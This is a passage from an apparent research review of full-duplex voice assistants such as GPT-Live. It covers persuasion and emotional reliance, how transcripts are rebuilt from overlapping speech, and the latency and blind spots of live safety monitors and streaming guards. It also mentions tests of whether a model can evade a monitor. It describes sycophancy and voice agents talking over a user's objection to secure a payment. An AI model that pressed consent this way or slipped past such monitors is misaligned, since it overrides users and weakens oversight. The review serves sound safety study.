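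People found sycophantic conversations more pleasant and felt more strongly that the AI was persuasive, but their opinions didn't change more. This offers only limited reassurance about flattery, because around nine in ten conversations were sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison. The margin of error was about half a point in either direction, larger than the whole effect of arguing that feminism had gone too far. The AI's sycophancy also varied naturally, so the comparison can't establish cause.

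Frantzi and colleagues tested a system in which a separate model read GPT-4o's replies aloud and people could interrupt. They call it full-duplex, but it is closer to a cascade with barge-in than to GPT-Live. Their trial shows that a spoken conversation can shift opinions. Because they didn't test a written version or one that people couldn't interrupt, we don't know whether speech or the freedom to interrupt added anything.

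*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) included both speech and text, with GPT-5 as the persuader. The spoken version was turn-based. People recorded clips of up to 30 seconds, saw a transcript and went through four rounds. The 24 people in this group moved towards the AI's position significantly more than a control group who had chatted about something unrelated, and so did two groups who used text. The published totals imply that the control group had only nine people. The tests compare each group with the control group, not speech with text, so they don't show which is more persuasive.

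Jain and Wang (2026) made a much larger comparison of speech and writing in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, which analysed 957 debates between students and an AI. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the written ones, and were associated with more divergent ideation. The study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

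### Does back-and-forth add anything?

Research on written conversations gives a better idea of how much interaction matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared UK adults who read a single message from an AI with those who exchanged messages with it. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the single message with GPT-4o and 52 per cent more persuasive with GPT-4.5. It added about three percentage points to an effect of about seven. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original change in people's views remained.

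*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found interactive formats more persuasive than single messages after controlling for other differences between studies. But it included few studies, and the difference wasn't consistently significant when conversation format was examined on its own. By contrast, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which messages tailored to the reader and deeper conversations were no more persuasive than one basic argument.

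It's reasonable to expect full duplex to have some effect, because if answering people's objections makes an AI more persuasive, answering them sooner might make it even more so. But all the conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* had clear turns, and people could reread a message or think for a minute before replying. The extra persuasion from answering objections may come from what the AI says, in which case saying it half a second earlier would add very little.

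### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

The main evidence on voice and emotional reliance comes from a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive, and to personal subjects, impersonal subjects or a free choice of subject. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers registered their question about voice and text before the trial began.

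They measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, with questions on topics such as distress at being without the chatbot. Near the start, the average was 1.45. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with the neutral voice ended 0.07 points lower than those with text, and those with the engaging voice ended 0.11 points lower. The differences are small, but they go against the idea that a warmer voice must make people more dependent. The advantage faded with heavy use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use, than heavy users of text.

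Comparing people at equal amounts of use may also hide part of the effect. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. People who spent more time also tended to be more dependent. If an engaging voice keeps people talking and longer conversations make them more dependent, the comparison removes that effect. But listening to an answer takes longer than reading it, and people who are already dependent may choose to talk more, so the extra minutes don't prove that the voice did any harm.

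The trial by Fang and colleagues is good evidence about a month of ordinary voice use, but it didn't test whether the chatbot could change anyone's mind. It also didn't test what would happen if the chatbot murmured and spoke over people, because ChatGPT's voice mode was turn-based in 2025. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and the instructions for the two voices changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded.

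### GPT-Live's scores for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares the full-duplex models with the turn-based Advanced Voice Mode they replaced. The table shows the scores for handling emotional reliance, where higher is better. "Mini" refers to the smaller models.

| Prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
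| From real users | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The synthetic prompts were based on OpenAI's safety policies and converted to speech. The real ones came from people who had agreed to share their recordings, and often involved longer histories and more ambiguous situations. OpenAI warns that good results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use. This could explain why GPT-Live-1 improved on one set and did worse on the other.

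The fall from 0.88 to 0.82 wasn't statistically significant, so it may be chance, but it could equally be a real decline that the test was too small to confirm. The card doesn't give the number of prompts. The fall is slightly more worrying because OpenAI built the real-user set around cases where the old voice mode hadn't responded ideally, which ought to favour any new model. GPT-Live-1 did improve sharply on illicit behaviour, from 0.74 to 0.97.

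Neither test measures what happens to users. OpenAI graded one generated response to each prompt, and the tests did not follow users over time to see whether they slept badly, dropped their friends or felt they couldn't do without the voice. A person could become reliant through hundreds of pleasant conversations in which every response would earn a good grade. The prompts are also deliberately difficult, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 18 per cent of ordinary conversations go wrong.

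The card's score tables also have no category for manipulation, although the people OpenAI asked to attack the models looked at scams and manipulation. At launch, OpenAI promised to monitor emotional reliance over the longer term, which could fill part of this gap if the company publishes the results.

### What a pleasant voice is worth

OpenAI tested GPT-Live for pleasantness and conversational flow. People preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7 per cent of comparisons and the mini version in 69.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. These large margins are evidence that people like the new voice, but they don't show that it has more influence over them, since someone may enjoy talking to an assistant and still reject its suggestions. *The AI's Poker Face* found roughly this pattern with sycophancy, which was associated with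 enjoyment but not with a change of mind.

Still, if people prefer an assistant that murmurs warmly and never leaves an awkward silence, training on their preferences will reinforce both habits, whether or not they make users think less carefully. OpenAI had a similar problem with text in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic and prone to validating people's doubts and fueling their anger.

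A business that uses a voice agent for sales has a more direct incentive. It can count how many calls end in a purchase, try a different pace or a quicker reply to silence, and keep whichever sells more, within whatever limits the law sets. This can lead to manipulation that nobody intended, because the sales figures count a customer who didn't get a chance to refuse the same as one who found the offer convincing.

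### Reasons to doubt that timing matters much

Sceptics can point out that what the AI says seems to matter a great deal. PsyPost describes trials in the United States, Canada and Poland, led by Hause Lin, in which voters debated a chatbot by text. In the American trial, conversations of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. When the chatbot couldn't use facts and evidence, it was less than half as persuasive. If facts account for most of the persuasion, speech may even be a handicap because it is slower than text. The ten-minute conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* contained about 1,300 words from both sides together, and a chatbot could put that many on a screen in a minute or two.

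Full duplex may also help people resist manipulation. A user who can say "Hang on, is that true?" in the middle of a claim doesn't have to remember the objection until the AI finishes speaking. The commercial systems that Dong and colleagues tested reliably stopped when interrupted. People could interrupt the AI in the feminism trial too, but their opinions still shifted, so being able to interrupt did not fully protect them. The trial had no comparison group that couldn't interrupt, so it can't show whether interrupting reduced the effect.

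These are good reasons not to assume that full-duplex AI is more manipulative. They are weaker reasons to think it is safe, because most of this research concerns political opinions, which people report on a questionnaire after the conversation, whereas a purchase can depend on one "yes" during it. Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message from the AI. About half barely changed their opinion, while the others tended to change it a lot early on and then partly drift back. Someone who agreed to the meal plan when they were most persuaded would already be paying nine pounds a month by the time their opinion drifted back.

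### An experiment that would isolate turn-taking

To find out what full duplex adds, researchers would have to keep the voice, the language model and the facts the same, and change only the turn-taking. They could randomly assign people to four versions of one assistant:

| Version | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Turn-based | Replies after one second of silence and stops when the user interrupts |
| Patient | Full-duplex, but stays quiet during the user's pauses and never murmurs |
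| Murmuring | Like the patient version, but says "mhmm" while the user talks |
| Pressing | Full-duplex, and makes its next point whenever the user hesitates |

All four versions would draw their arguments from the same fixed list, because otherwise the pressing version might be more persuasive simply because its arguments were better. The difference between the turn-based and patient versions would then show the effect of the architecture, while the other two would show what a company could do with it.

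Each person would start with a real ten-pound bonus and receive two offers in random order. The good offer would be to swap two pounds for a voucher worth four pounds, and the bad offer would be to swap four pounds for a voucher worth two. The assistant would say only true things about both. An assistant that persuades by giving reasons should mostly increase acceptance of the good offer. If the pressing version also made more people accept the bad offer, and many of them reversed the decision when asked the next day, that would be strong evidence that it had bypassed their judgement.

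There are precedents for most of this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers on donations of real money, and in another study limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human writing speed. So researchers can measure decisions that involve real money, and they can control pace separately from content. To test whether the timing of the murmurs matters, they could add a group who hear them at moments copied from somebody else's conversation. If those murmurs worked just as well, the sound alone would be enough, as Cho and colleagues' study, which used preset murmurs, hints.

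The trial would have to be large. If 20 per cent of people took the bad offer from the turn-based assistant, detecting a rise to 25 per cent would take about 1,100 people per version, or 4,400 in all. Nearly the same number took part in the phone calls described in *The Sound of Persuasion*.

Moore and colleagues tracked people's opinions by asking a question after each message, but stopping a full-duplex conversation to do this would bring back turns. Political researchers have long recorded people's reactions continuously while they watch or listen, and a dial that people adjust as they talk could do the same here. Measuring emotional reliance would need a separate trial, at least as long as Fang and colleagues' 28 days, with a turn-based group, a full-duplex group and a group who don't use a chatbot.

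## How can a conversation without clear turns be monitored?

Trials like these would take months, and people are already using the products. Providers have to monitor those conversations now, mostly with methods designed for typed messages.

Turns make a typed chat easier to monitor. When the cook types to a chatbot, pressing "send" marks the message as finished, and the software records who wrote it and which message it answers. The provider can also hold the chatbot's reply for a moment to check it before it appears on the screen.

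With a full-duplex voice, the cook may still be adding to a request while the AI answers it, and a partner may call out from the next room. The cook also hears the beginning of a sentence before the AI has finished it.

*AVTR-1* (2026), which describes software for animating a talking face, notes that a model such as Moshi has no turns, but its speech still starts and stops. Those boundaries are enough to keep the lips in time with the voice, but a monitor also needs to identify what each stretch of speech was responding to.

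### Turning speech back into messages

Uberti and Malkani describe how OpenAI's server rebuilds separate messages from GPT-Live's continuous audio for ChatGPT's display and parts of the company's analytics and safety systems. As audio arrives, the server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor, and builds a queue of messages. The newest message is provisional, so its words, timing and even speaker can change. The server makes the message final once someone has held the floor long enough for a confident inference.

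The server keeps a speculative view of the ongoing conversation and an authoritative record of what was said. ChatGPT's screen uses the speculative view because what it displays can be corrected later, while the analytics logs need the final transcript. Finalising messages too early breaks the history into fragments and makes their order unstable, while waiting too long delays everything that depends on the transcript.

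Uberti and Malkani don't say which view the safety systems use. A monitor that used the speculative view could react sooner, but sometimes to words that the server later changed. A monitor that waited for the final record might react only after the AI had finished its sentence.

Overlapping speech is the hardest part to monitor. If the AI murmurs "mm hm" while the user is talking, the server may not make that a separate message, but it often does for a longer interjection. When the user speaks in the middle of the AI's answer, OpenAI prioritizes keeping the displayed answer in one piece.

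In an invented example, the assistant says, "Rosa's has a table on Friday, and they take a forty-pound deposit. Shall I pay it?" At 2.5 words a second, it finishes "Friday" after 2.4 seconds and the question after 6.4 seconds. The table lists three things the cook might do and a misleading record that could result from each.

| What the cook does | Where the record puts it | What a reader would think |
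|---|---|---|
| Murmurs "mm-hm" after "Friday" | After "Shall I pay it?" | The cook agreed to pay |
| Says "No, Saturday" after "Friday", but the assistant keeps talking | After "Shall I pay it?" | The cook waited for the question and then answered it |
| Says "Yes, pay it," then adds "no, wait" just as the assistant says "Paying now" | All of it before "Paying now" | The assistant ignored a clear retraction |

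The second record omits a failure, because the transcript shows an orderly conversation when the assistant talked over an objection for four seconds. The third makes the assistant look worse than it was, because "no, wait" came too late to affect the start of its reply. Leaving out all the user's murmurs would also be unsafe, because an "mm-hm" after the question could be an answer.

Nobody has published how often OpenAI's server makes mistakes like these. Keeping the start and end times of each remark would prevent most of the confusion, if the people and software reading the record used them.

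A record can also include words that the user never heard, because an interrupted system may already have generated speech that it never plays. *Voice-Light* (2026) describes a cascaded full-duplex agent that adds only played audio to its lasting history. The user's browser reports every 80 milliseconds which audio it has played, and the agent keeps cancelled words separately as diagnostic evidence. A reviewer should use the history to check what the cook agreed to, and an engineer needs the cancelled words to see what the AI was about to say.

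### What a live monitor can do

A live monitor is an automated check that runs during the conversation and can change or end it. In the GPT-Live system card, OpenAI says it checks both the user's speech and the model's output. The system can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text, or end the conversation.

For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI can also give worse service to people who repeatedly misuse the model, and it takes action against their accounts where necessary.

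Of these interventions, steering disrupts the conversation least, but the user may not notice it. If the voice moves smoothly to another topic, the cook can't tell whether a safeguard or the model itself changed the subject. The user will notice if the call ends, but can't then explain a misunderstanding, as a cook who had asked how to kill a lobster might reasonably want to.

The card doesn't cover how quickly the interventions work or how often they trigger by mistake. OpenAI's red teamers, people it asked to attack the models, tested them without the system-level safeguards. Their findings therefore concern the models' training and give little evidence of whether a live monitor would have stopped a bad answer in time.

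### Checking an answer before it is finished

A monitor can check the whole response, each sentence, or each token, which is usually a word or part of one. Waiting for the whole response gives the monitor the most context, but by then a voice AI has already spoken all of it. Checking each token lets the monitor react sooner, but it often can't tell from a few words how a sentence will end.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks text one sentence at a time. The system holds back each sentence while a smaller model checks it and the main model writes the next one. The paper compares this system with other guards on five sets of text responses. The table shows averages for three of the guards, and two of those averages were calculated from the published scores.

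| Guard | Designed to check | Unsafe responses caught within two sentences | Safe responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | Sentences | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | Tokens | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | Whole responses | 80.1% | 22.3% |

WildGuard raised false alarms partly because it was run on unfinished responses, which it wasn't designed for. SentGuard also had an advantage on one of the five sets, which its developers created along with its training data.

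Token checks can work better if the guard predicts where a response is heading. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called StreamGuard to do this. For each unfinished response in the training data, they had other models write several possible endings, scored how harmful the endings were, and used the average score as the training target. An opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing it are harmful, so it should score high.

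On 813 unsafe text responses, the largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6 per cent on time, meaning before the end of the first unsafe sentence. It flagged 2.5 per cent late and missed 4.9 per cent. In a separate test on safe responses worded similarly to unsafe ones, it wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent. This definition of "on time" is reasonable for text that the provider can hold back, but in speech a listener could hear almost all of a twelve-word unsafe sentence, nearly five seconds, before an on-time alarm.

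### Keeping up with the model

A monitor also has to work fast enough. The useful figure is the ratio of checking time to generation time:

> time to check a piece of output ÷ time to generate it

If the ratio of processing time to output time is below 1, a monitor running alongside the model can keep up. If the ratio is 1.2, the monitor takes 12 seconds to process every 10 seconds of output, so it falls two seconds further behind each time.

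Kavumba and colleagues measured several guards, which took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. This was 0.243 to 0.969 times as long as a model of 8 billion parameters needs to generate a token (about 10 milliseconds), and 0.024 to 0.096 times as long as a slower model of 70 billion parameters needs. A guard that barely keeps up with the smaller model can therefore easily keep up with the larger one.

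*AERIC* (2026) reports less encouraging figures for the total time. Generating up to 64 tokens took about 1.16 seconds without a guard and 2.09 seconds with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, an increase of about 79 per cent. Two guards that repeatedly checked the growing response brought the total to 3.03 and 3.69 seconds. These figures add the guard's time to the model's. If the two run in parallel, as in SentGuard, the user avoids most of the extra wait.

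Yu and colleagues estimated how much delay parallel checking avoids. Their average response had 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping to check after every chunk would add 576 milliseconds, while checking in parallel would usually add only 36, for the last chunk. The estimate for parallel checking rose to 102.5 milliseconds when the main model wrote so fast that the guard fell slightly behind.

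The fastest guards use the main model's own internal state. AERIC, which works this way, brought the total in its test to only 1.19 seconds. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported a delay of less than half a millisecond per token. Providers can use these methods on their own models, but outside auditors can't use them without access to a model's internal state.

These results all come from text, except that Li and colleagues also tested models that take in images. The results suggest that speed alone needn't be a problem when monitoring a full-duplex voice model. A model like Moshi produces a frame every 80 milliseconds, and the slowest guard that Kavumba and colleagues timed would need only about an eighth of that for one decision.

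Sentence checks are harder to apply to speech because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, unsafe content in audio may unfold continuously without clear sentence boundaries. A full-duplex model also leaves less time to check a sentence before the user hears it. In a cascade, the language model can write ten tokens in an eighth of a second, and speaking them takes about three seconds, so a guard can check the whole sentence before playback starts. A full-duplex model can't safely write that far ahead, because what it should say next depends on what the user does in those three seconds.

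Answers from a background model are an exception. The system can check the text before the voice says it, though the voice model may reword it.

### How many words get through

A short buffer is possible in full duplex too. The system holds each piece of audio briefly before playing it, so that the monitor has time to react. The number of words the user hears before the cut-off is roughly

> r × max(0, d − b)

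where *r* is the speech rate in words a second, *d* is the detection delay and *b* is the length of the buffer. The delay runs from the moment the model starts producing unsafe speech to the moment the system stops playing it. If the monitor raises the alarm early enough, *d* − *b* is zero or less and the user hears nothing unsafe.

Suppose the model needs 0.8 seconds to produce enough words for their meaning to be clear, the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to transcribe and judge them, and the command to stop takes 0.1 seconds to reach the phone. The detection delay is then 1.2 seconds. With a buffer of 0.2 seconds and speech at 2.5 words a second, the user hears 2.5 × (1.2 − 0.2), or 2.5 words, before the speech stops.

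That might not matter for long and complicated instructions, because part of them is useless without the rest. But the two words "Use water" are dangerous advice for a cook whose oil is on fire.

A longer buffer would catch those words, but it would also delay everything the AI says, including harmless answers. The next table uses the same detection delay and assumes that, without a buffer, the AI would start replying after 0.4 seconds, the figure Thinking Machines gives for its model.

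| Buffer (seconds) | Unsafe words heard | Time before every reply (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.6 |

With a 1.2-second delay, the user never hears the unsafe words, but the AI takes four times as long to answer and loses much of the advantage of full duplex. It would also be slower to stop when interrupted, unless the system discarded the held audio as soon as the model went quiet. Its murmurs would arrive 1.2 seconds late, so an "mhmm" meant for one sentence could come during the next.

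A provider could use a longer buffer only for risky subjects. But the monitor would have to detect the subject before the risky sentence begins, and the user would hear the AI suddenly slow down.

### What a transcript leaves out

The simplest way to monitor speech is to transcribe it and check the text. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts the resulting delay at 250 to 320 milliseconds and describes two other problems. The transcript doesn't record whispering, stress in the voice or signs that the speech is synthetic. It can also contain mistakes that change the meaning, such as "transfer 100" instead of "transfer 1000".

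A provider may not need to transcribe the AI's own speech, because some models produce text along with the audio. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 gives developers the text of its responses as well as transcripts of the user's speech. This avoids transcription errors in the AI's half of the conversation, but neither text shows by itself that the AI was talking over the cook.

Small transcription errors can matter a lot. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) took 100 safe synthetic conversations and replaced one turn at a time with something unsafe, at five levels of severity, which produced 24,000 versions. AI judges scored each conversation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The researchers measured how far a judge's average score fell from the safe originals at each level of severity, and called the smallest of the five falls the judge's sensitivity.

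The most sensitive judge in the main comparison was LLaMA, a language model that received only text. Its sensitivity dropped from 0.457 with perfect transcripts to 0.282 or 0.288 with automatic ones, depending on the version of the transcription software. The better version got only about 2 per cent of the words wrong in the unsafe turns.

Ivry and Watanabe think the errors fell on the few words that made a turn unsafe. This is plausible, but the number of errors can't be the only factor, since the version with a 5 per cent error rate did no worse. They suggest that it also matters which words were wrong and whether the transcription changed the structure of the turns. If so, full duplex may make monitoring harder, because a server has to infer the structure as well as the words.

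On average, judges ranked the severity of hateful and deceptive speech better when they had the audio as well as the transcript. The share of pairs they put in the right order rose from about 54 to 71 per cent for hate and from 61 to 76 per cent for deception. But the best sensitivity among the three main audio judges was only 0.280, about the same as LLaMA's with automatic transcripts, and the judge that reached it did equally well without the audio. Some judges also responded to the voice when the researchers had scrambled the words, though not always in a useful way.

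*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) uses separate models for the sound and the words. One checks the audio for sounds such as gunfire, a distressed scream, a child's voice or a public figure's voice, and another checks a transcript. A set of rules then combines the results, so a sexual remark in a child's voice can trigger a response that neither the voice nor the words would trigger alone.

Across seven tests, AudioGuard was right 87.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for Gemini 3 and 67.2 per cent for GPT-Audio. Most of its lead came from the researchers' own tests, which they built around the risks that AudioGuard is meant to detect. They also left out unsafe examples that transcript checks could already catch. On the four outside tests, AudioGuard beat the better of the two rivals by 1 to 6 percentage points, which is a fairer estimate of its advantage.

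AudioGuard took 1.423 seconds per sample. If that were the whole detection delay, a user with a 0.2-second buffer would hear about three words before the cut-off. But the system needs some audio before it can start. If it waited for a three-second clip and the clip began with the unsafe words, the user would hear between ten and eleven words.

These monitors look for harmful content, so they would not flag the assistant for saying something polite about a deposit while the cook was trying to say "No, Saturday." A monitor could catch that using much simpler information, namely how long the AI keeps talking after the user starts. It would still have to distinguish an objection from a cough or a murmur, and the benchmarks on interruptions suggest this is difficult.

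### Little written reasoning to inspect

Some text models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search it for signs of a problem that the answer doesn't show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nearly thirty pages on how well the model can be monitored, including tests of how well it can control its written reasoning and whether it can evade a monitor. The system card for GPT-Live has no such section.

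A fast voice model probably has much less reasoning to show. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* that a full-duplex model has to commit to its output every few milliseconds, with no pause to deliberate. Even Moshi's "Inner Monologue" contains only the words Moshi speaks, so it wouldn't show why the model interrupted the cook or kept talking.

When the voice model delegates a task, the background model may leave written reasoning about which restaurant to choose. But the voice model decides how to present the choice and what to do if the cook hesitates, and these decisions matter most for pressure and consent.

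Some researchers are trying to give voice models more room to reason. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes a model that reasons in the background while it talks to fill the silence. In the main tests it generated reasoning at 40 tokens a second, many times faster than anyone speaks, so the user can hear only a small part of it. *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) describes a model that instead writes visible text while it listens and speaks. According to the paper, this makes the model easier to inspect than speech alone, but the text isn't guaranteed to be correct or faithful. The paper recommends checking the written and spoken output together, since the user may act on the spoken summary before reading the rest.

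### Testing with a partner who reacts

Providers can find some problems before release, but the usual tests leave out much of the conversation. OpenAI got its emotional-reliance scores for GPT-Live by testing single responses. Such tests can show whether the model gives a dangerous answer to a dangerous question, but not what it does when the user interrupts that answer and pushes back.

Tests of timing use longer stretches of audio, though often only slightly longer. Dong and colleagues' examples in DuplexAct last about ten seconds on average. Fixed recordings continue the same way whatever the model says, and even in the live exchanges, the user's remarks were recorded beforehand.

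OpenAI also tested GPT-Live silently on real conversations. According to Uberti and Malkani, the company sent a small but growing share of voice sessions to both the old system and the new one, while users heard only the old one. This exposed problems with capacity, long sessions and distant servers that smaller tests had missed. But the method has the same weakness as a fixed recording for studying how people and the AI influence each other, because users were responding to the old voice and could not interrupt GPT-Live or agree to something it had said.

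Kim and colleagues let full-duplex models talk to each other in pairs. Each model received the other's speech after an 80-millisecond delay. The researchers gave both models private roles in 140 scenarios, some cooperative and some in conflict, and recorded 7,560 one-minute conversations among PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat.

In one kind of scenario, one model had a secret and the other tried to get it. The same secret-holder gave the secret away in 39 to 63 per cent of conversations, depending on which model was asking, so a test with only one questioner could have produced either figure.

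The partner affected some of a model's behaviours much more than others. About 74 per cent of the variation in how often a model cut into its partner's pauses came from the model, so recordings are a fairly good way to test this behaviour. But 65 per cent of the variation in how often it took over at the end of a turn came from the partner. PersonaPlex's average score for keeping to its role fell from 0.51 with a cooperative partner to 0.29 with one that kept changing the subject, while Raon's rose from 0.68 to 0.83.

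A conversation between two models is a poor substitute for one with a person, because models don't get tired, feel embarrassed about refusing or worry about dinner burning. One-minute conversations are also too short for trust or frustration to build up. Another language model assigned several of the scores from a transcript, which leaves out tone of voice. The method is most useful for finding models whose behaviour changes a lot with the partner, so that researchers can test those models with people.

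### The privacy cost of keeping audio

A reviewer would ideally listen to the conversation to find out whether the assistant talked over an objection. But the recording may also include details of the cook's health, a child's name or a quarrel in the next room. Even if the cook agreed to be recorded, their partner and guests may not know about it. Removing names from a transcript helps, but the recording still contains a recognisable voice.

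Before OpenAI used volunteers' recordings in its safety tests, it checked whether the volunteers had deleted the audio or opted out, and took steps to remove personal information and identifying details. This protects people better than using every recording, but the people who agree to share may differ from those who don't. Someone who talks to the AI about an illness or an abusive partner has more reason to refuse, and a failure could be especially serious for them.

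Automatic filters also make mistakes. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), researchers recorded people talking to AI agents on video calls and had GPT-4o check the transcripts. It rejected 131 of 263 recordings, 81 of them for personal information. After a manual review, the researchers restored 68 of the 131. The filter had sometimes mistaken details an agent gave about itself for a real person's private information. The researchers suggest separate rules for the human and the agent, which would require knowing who said what. The published figures don't show how much personal information the filter missed.

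A provider could log only when each side started and stopped speaking, without storing any words or audio. The log would show that the assistant talked for four seconds after the cook began speaking, but not whether the cook had said "No, Saturday" or "Ow, that's hot." A transcript would usually settle that, but it wouldn't show whether "fine" was cheerful or resigned. To check tone, the provider has to keep the audio, at least until the user has had time to complain.

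## Which designs and rules protect the user's control?

A recording can show afterwards whether the assistant talked over the cook, but by then the restaurant already has the deposit. The cook's control during the conversation depends on what the cook can press or say, how developers have built and trained the model, and what the law requires of companies. Most of these measures protect only one or two of the user's abilities to correct, refuse, reflect and monitor.

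### Buttons, requests and text

With push-to-talk, the user holds a button while speaking and then lets go. The cook could keep holding it through the half-second pause after "seven", so "No, sorry, Saturday" would arrive as part of the same request. The system wouldn't need a silence threshold or a prediction to judge when the user had finished, and a television couldn't interrupt it. This protects correction and reflection very well, but it requires a free hand. It also gives up much of what full duplex adds, since the user can't object mid-sentence without reaching for the button.

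jjtechish, in *HOW TO*, a guide to ChatGPT's voice mode, tells new users that there is no button to hold down. The Live option, which runs on GPT-Live, has other controls, and OpenAI describes them on its help page.

| Control | What it mainly protects | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mute the microphone | Talking to someone else or thinking aloud | Blocks corrections too |
| End the call | Stopping the voice | Work tasks can continue |
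| Say "Wait until I ask you to respond" | Reflecting | Long pauses and other sounds may still bring a response |
| Ask it to speak more slowly | Noticing mistakes and objecting in time | No precise speed setting |
| Read its words on the screen as it speaks | Noticing mistakes | The user has to look |

The exit button is the surest way to silence the voice because it works even if the model doesn't recognise an objection. But it does more than necessary when a user only wants to change a detail, such as the day.

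An assistant that speaks more slowly gives the user more time to object. Suppose it says, "There's a table on Friday at seven, and they'll hold it with a forty-pound deposit, so shall I go ahead?" Fifteen words follow "Friday", so at 2.5 words a second the user has six seconds to object before the question ends. At two words a second, the user has seven and a half seconds.

On-screen text helps a cook who missed "Friday" over the extractor fan. It's less useful for checking what the cook agreed to, because OpenAI warns that the saved transcript may not match what either side said, especially where they talked over each other.

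According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI plans to unveil a portable speaker before the end of 2026 that has no screen and relies entirely on GPT-Live. Its owner would need a physical stop button, and OpenAI would need to give users another way to approve actions, because ChatGPT on the web and phones accepts approval only on the screen.

ChatGPT users are also about to lose the choice of a turn-based voice. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reports that OpenAI will retire both older modes on 11 December 2026, although video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced until GPT-Live supports them. OpenAI says that nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses GPT-Live, and that voice use has nearly doubled since its release. OpenAI had planned to retire Standard in September 2025 but dropped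 the plan after complaints, according to InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026).

The nearest substitute in ChatGPT will be dictation. OpenAI's *Voice Dictation* explains that the user records a message, gets a transcription and can edit it before sending. The cook could change "Friday" to "Saturday" before the message reached the model. Dictation protects the user's ability to make corrections better than any full-duplex control does, but it requires hands and eyes, and the user loses the live conversation.

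### Asking the AI to stay quiet

OpenAI promises that ChatGPT Voice will stay quiet when asked, though its help page is less definite. Neither the promise nor the help page gives a success rate. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this rate for six other systems in *Instruct-FD*.

The study used 696 short conversations covering 29 situations, with synthetic speech for the user. Each system received one of five instructions: murmur at suitable moments, interrupt for a stated reason, listen silently, keep talking through the user's murmurs, or respond when the user interrupts. The instructions were in the system prompt, where a developer would put them, so the results don't show what happens when a user gives them aloud. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses from transcripts with a timestamp for every word. It agreed with human judges in 88.9 per cent of 180 checks.

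The best system, Gemini Live, followed its instructions in 64.4 per cent of the 912 tests, and the worst, Freeze-Omni, in 10.7 per cent. But a high score doesn't always mean that the instruction worked, because a system that rarely speaks will pass a test of silence whatever its prompt contains. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated each test without the instruction and judged the response by the same rule:

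> effect of the instruction = score with it − score without it

The table gives the scores, in per cent, for the two instructions most relevant to user oversight. The effects are in percentage points.

| System | Listened silently | Effect of the instruction | Responded to the user's interruption | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | 72.4 | +3.5 | 86.3 | +11.7 |
| PersonaPlex | 66.7 | +5.8 | 35.8 | +4.6 |
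| Fun-Audio-Chat | 90.7 | −2.2 | 5.4 | −11.2 |
| MiniCPM-o | 59.6 | +10.6 | 5.4 | +3.3 |
| Moshi | 12.8 | +1.9 | 12.0 | +1.7 |
| Freeze-Omni | 7.1 | −1.0 | 9.6 | +0.8 |

Fun-Audio-Chat was the best at listening silently, but it was just as quiet without the instruction. It also mostly ignored interruptions, so its silence while listening did not mean it would respond to a correction. Only MiniCPM-o showed a statistically significant improvement in listening.

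The instructions were clear enough. Eleven people heard the same conversations and chose what the model should do. When the right answer was to listen, they chose it 38.6 percentage points more often with the instruction than without it. But they were judging recordings, which is easier than taking part in a conversation.

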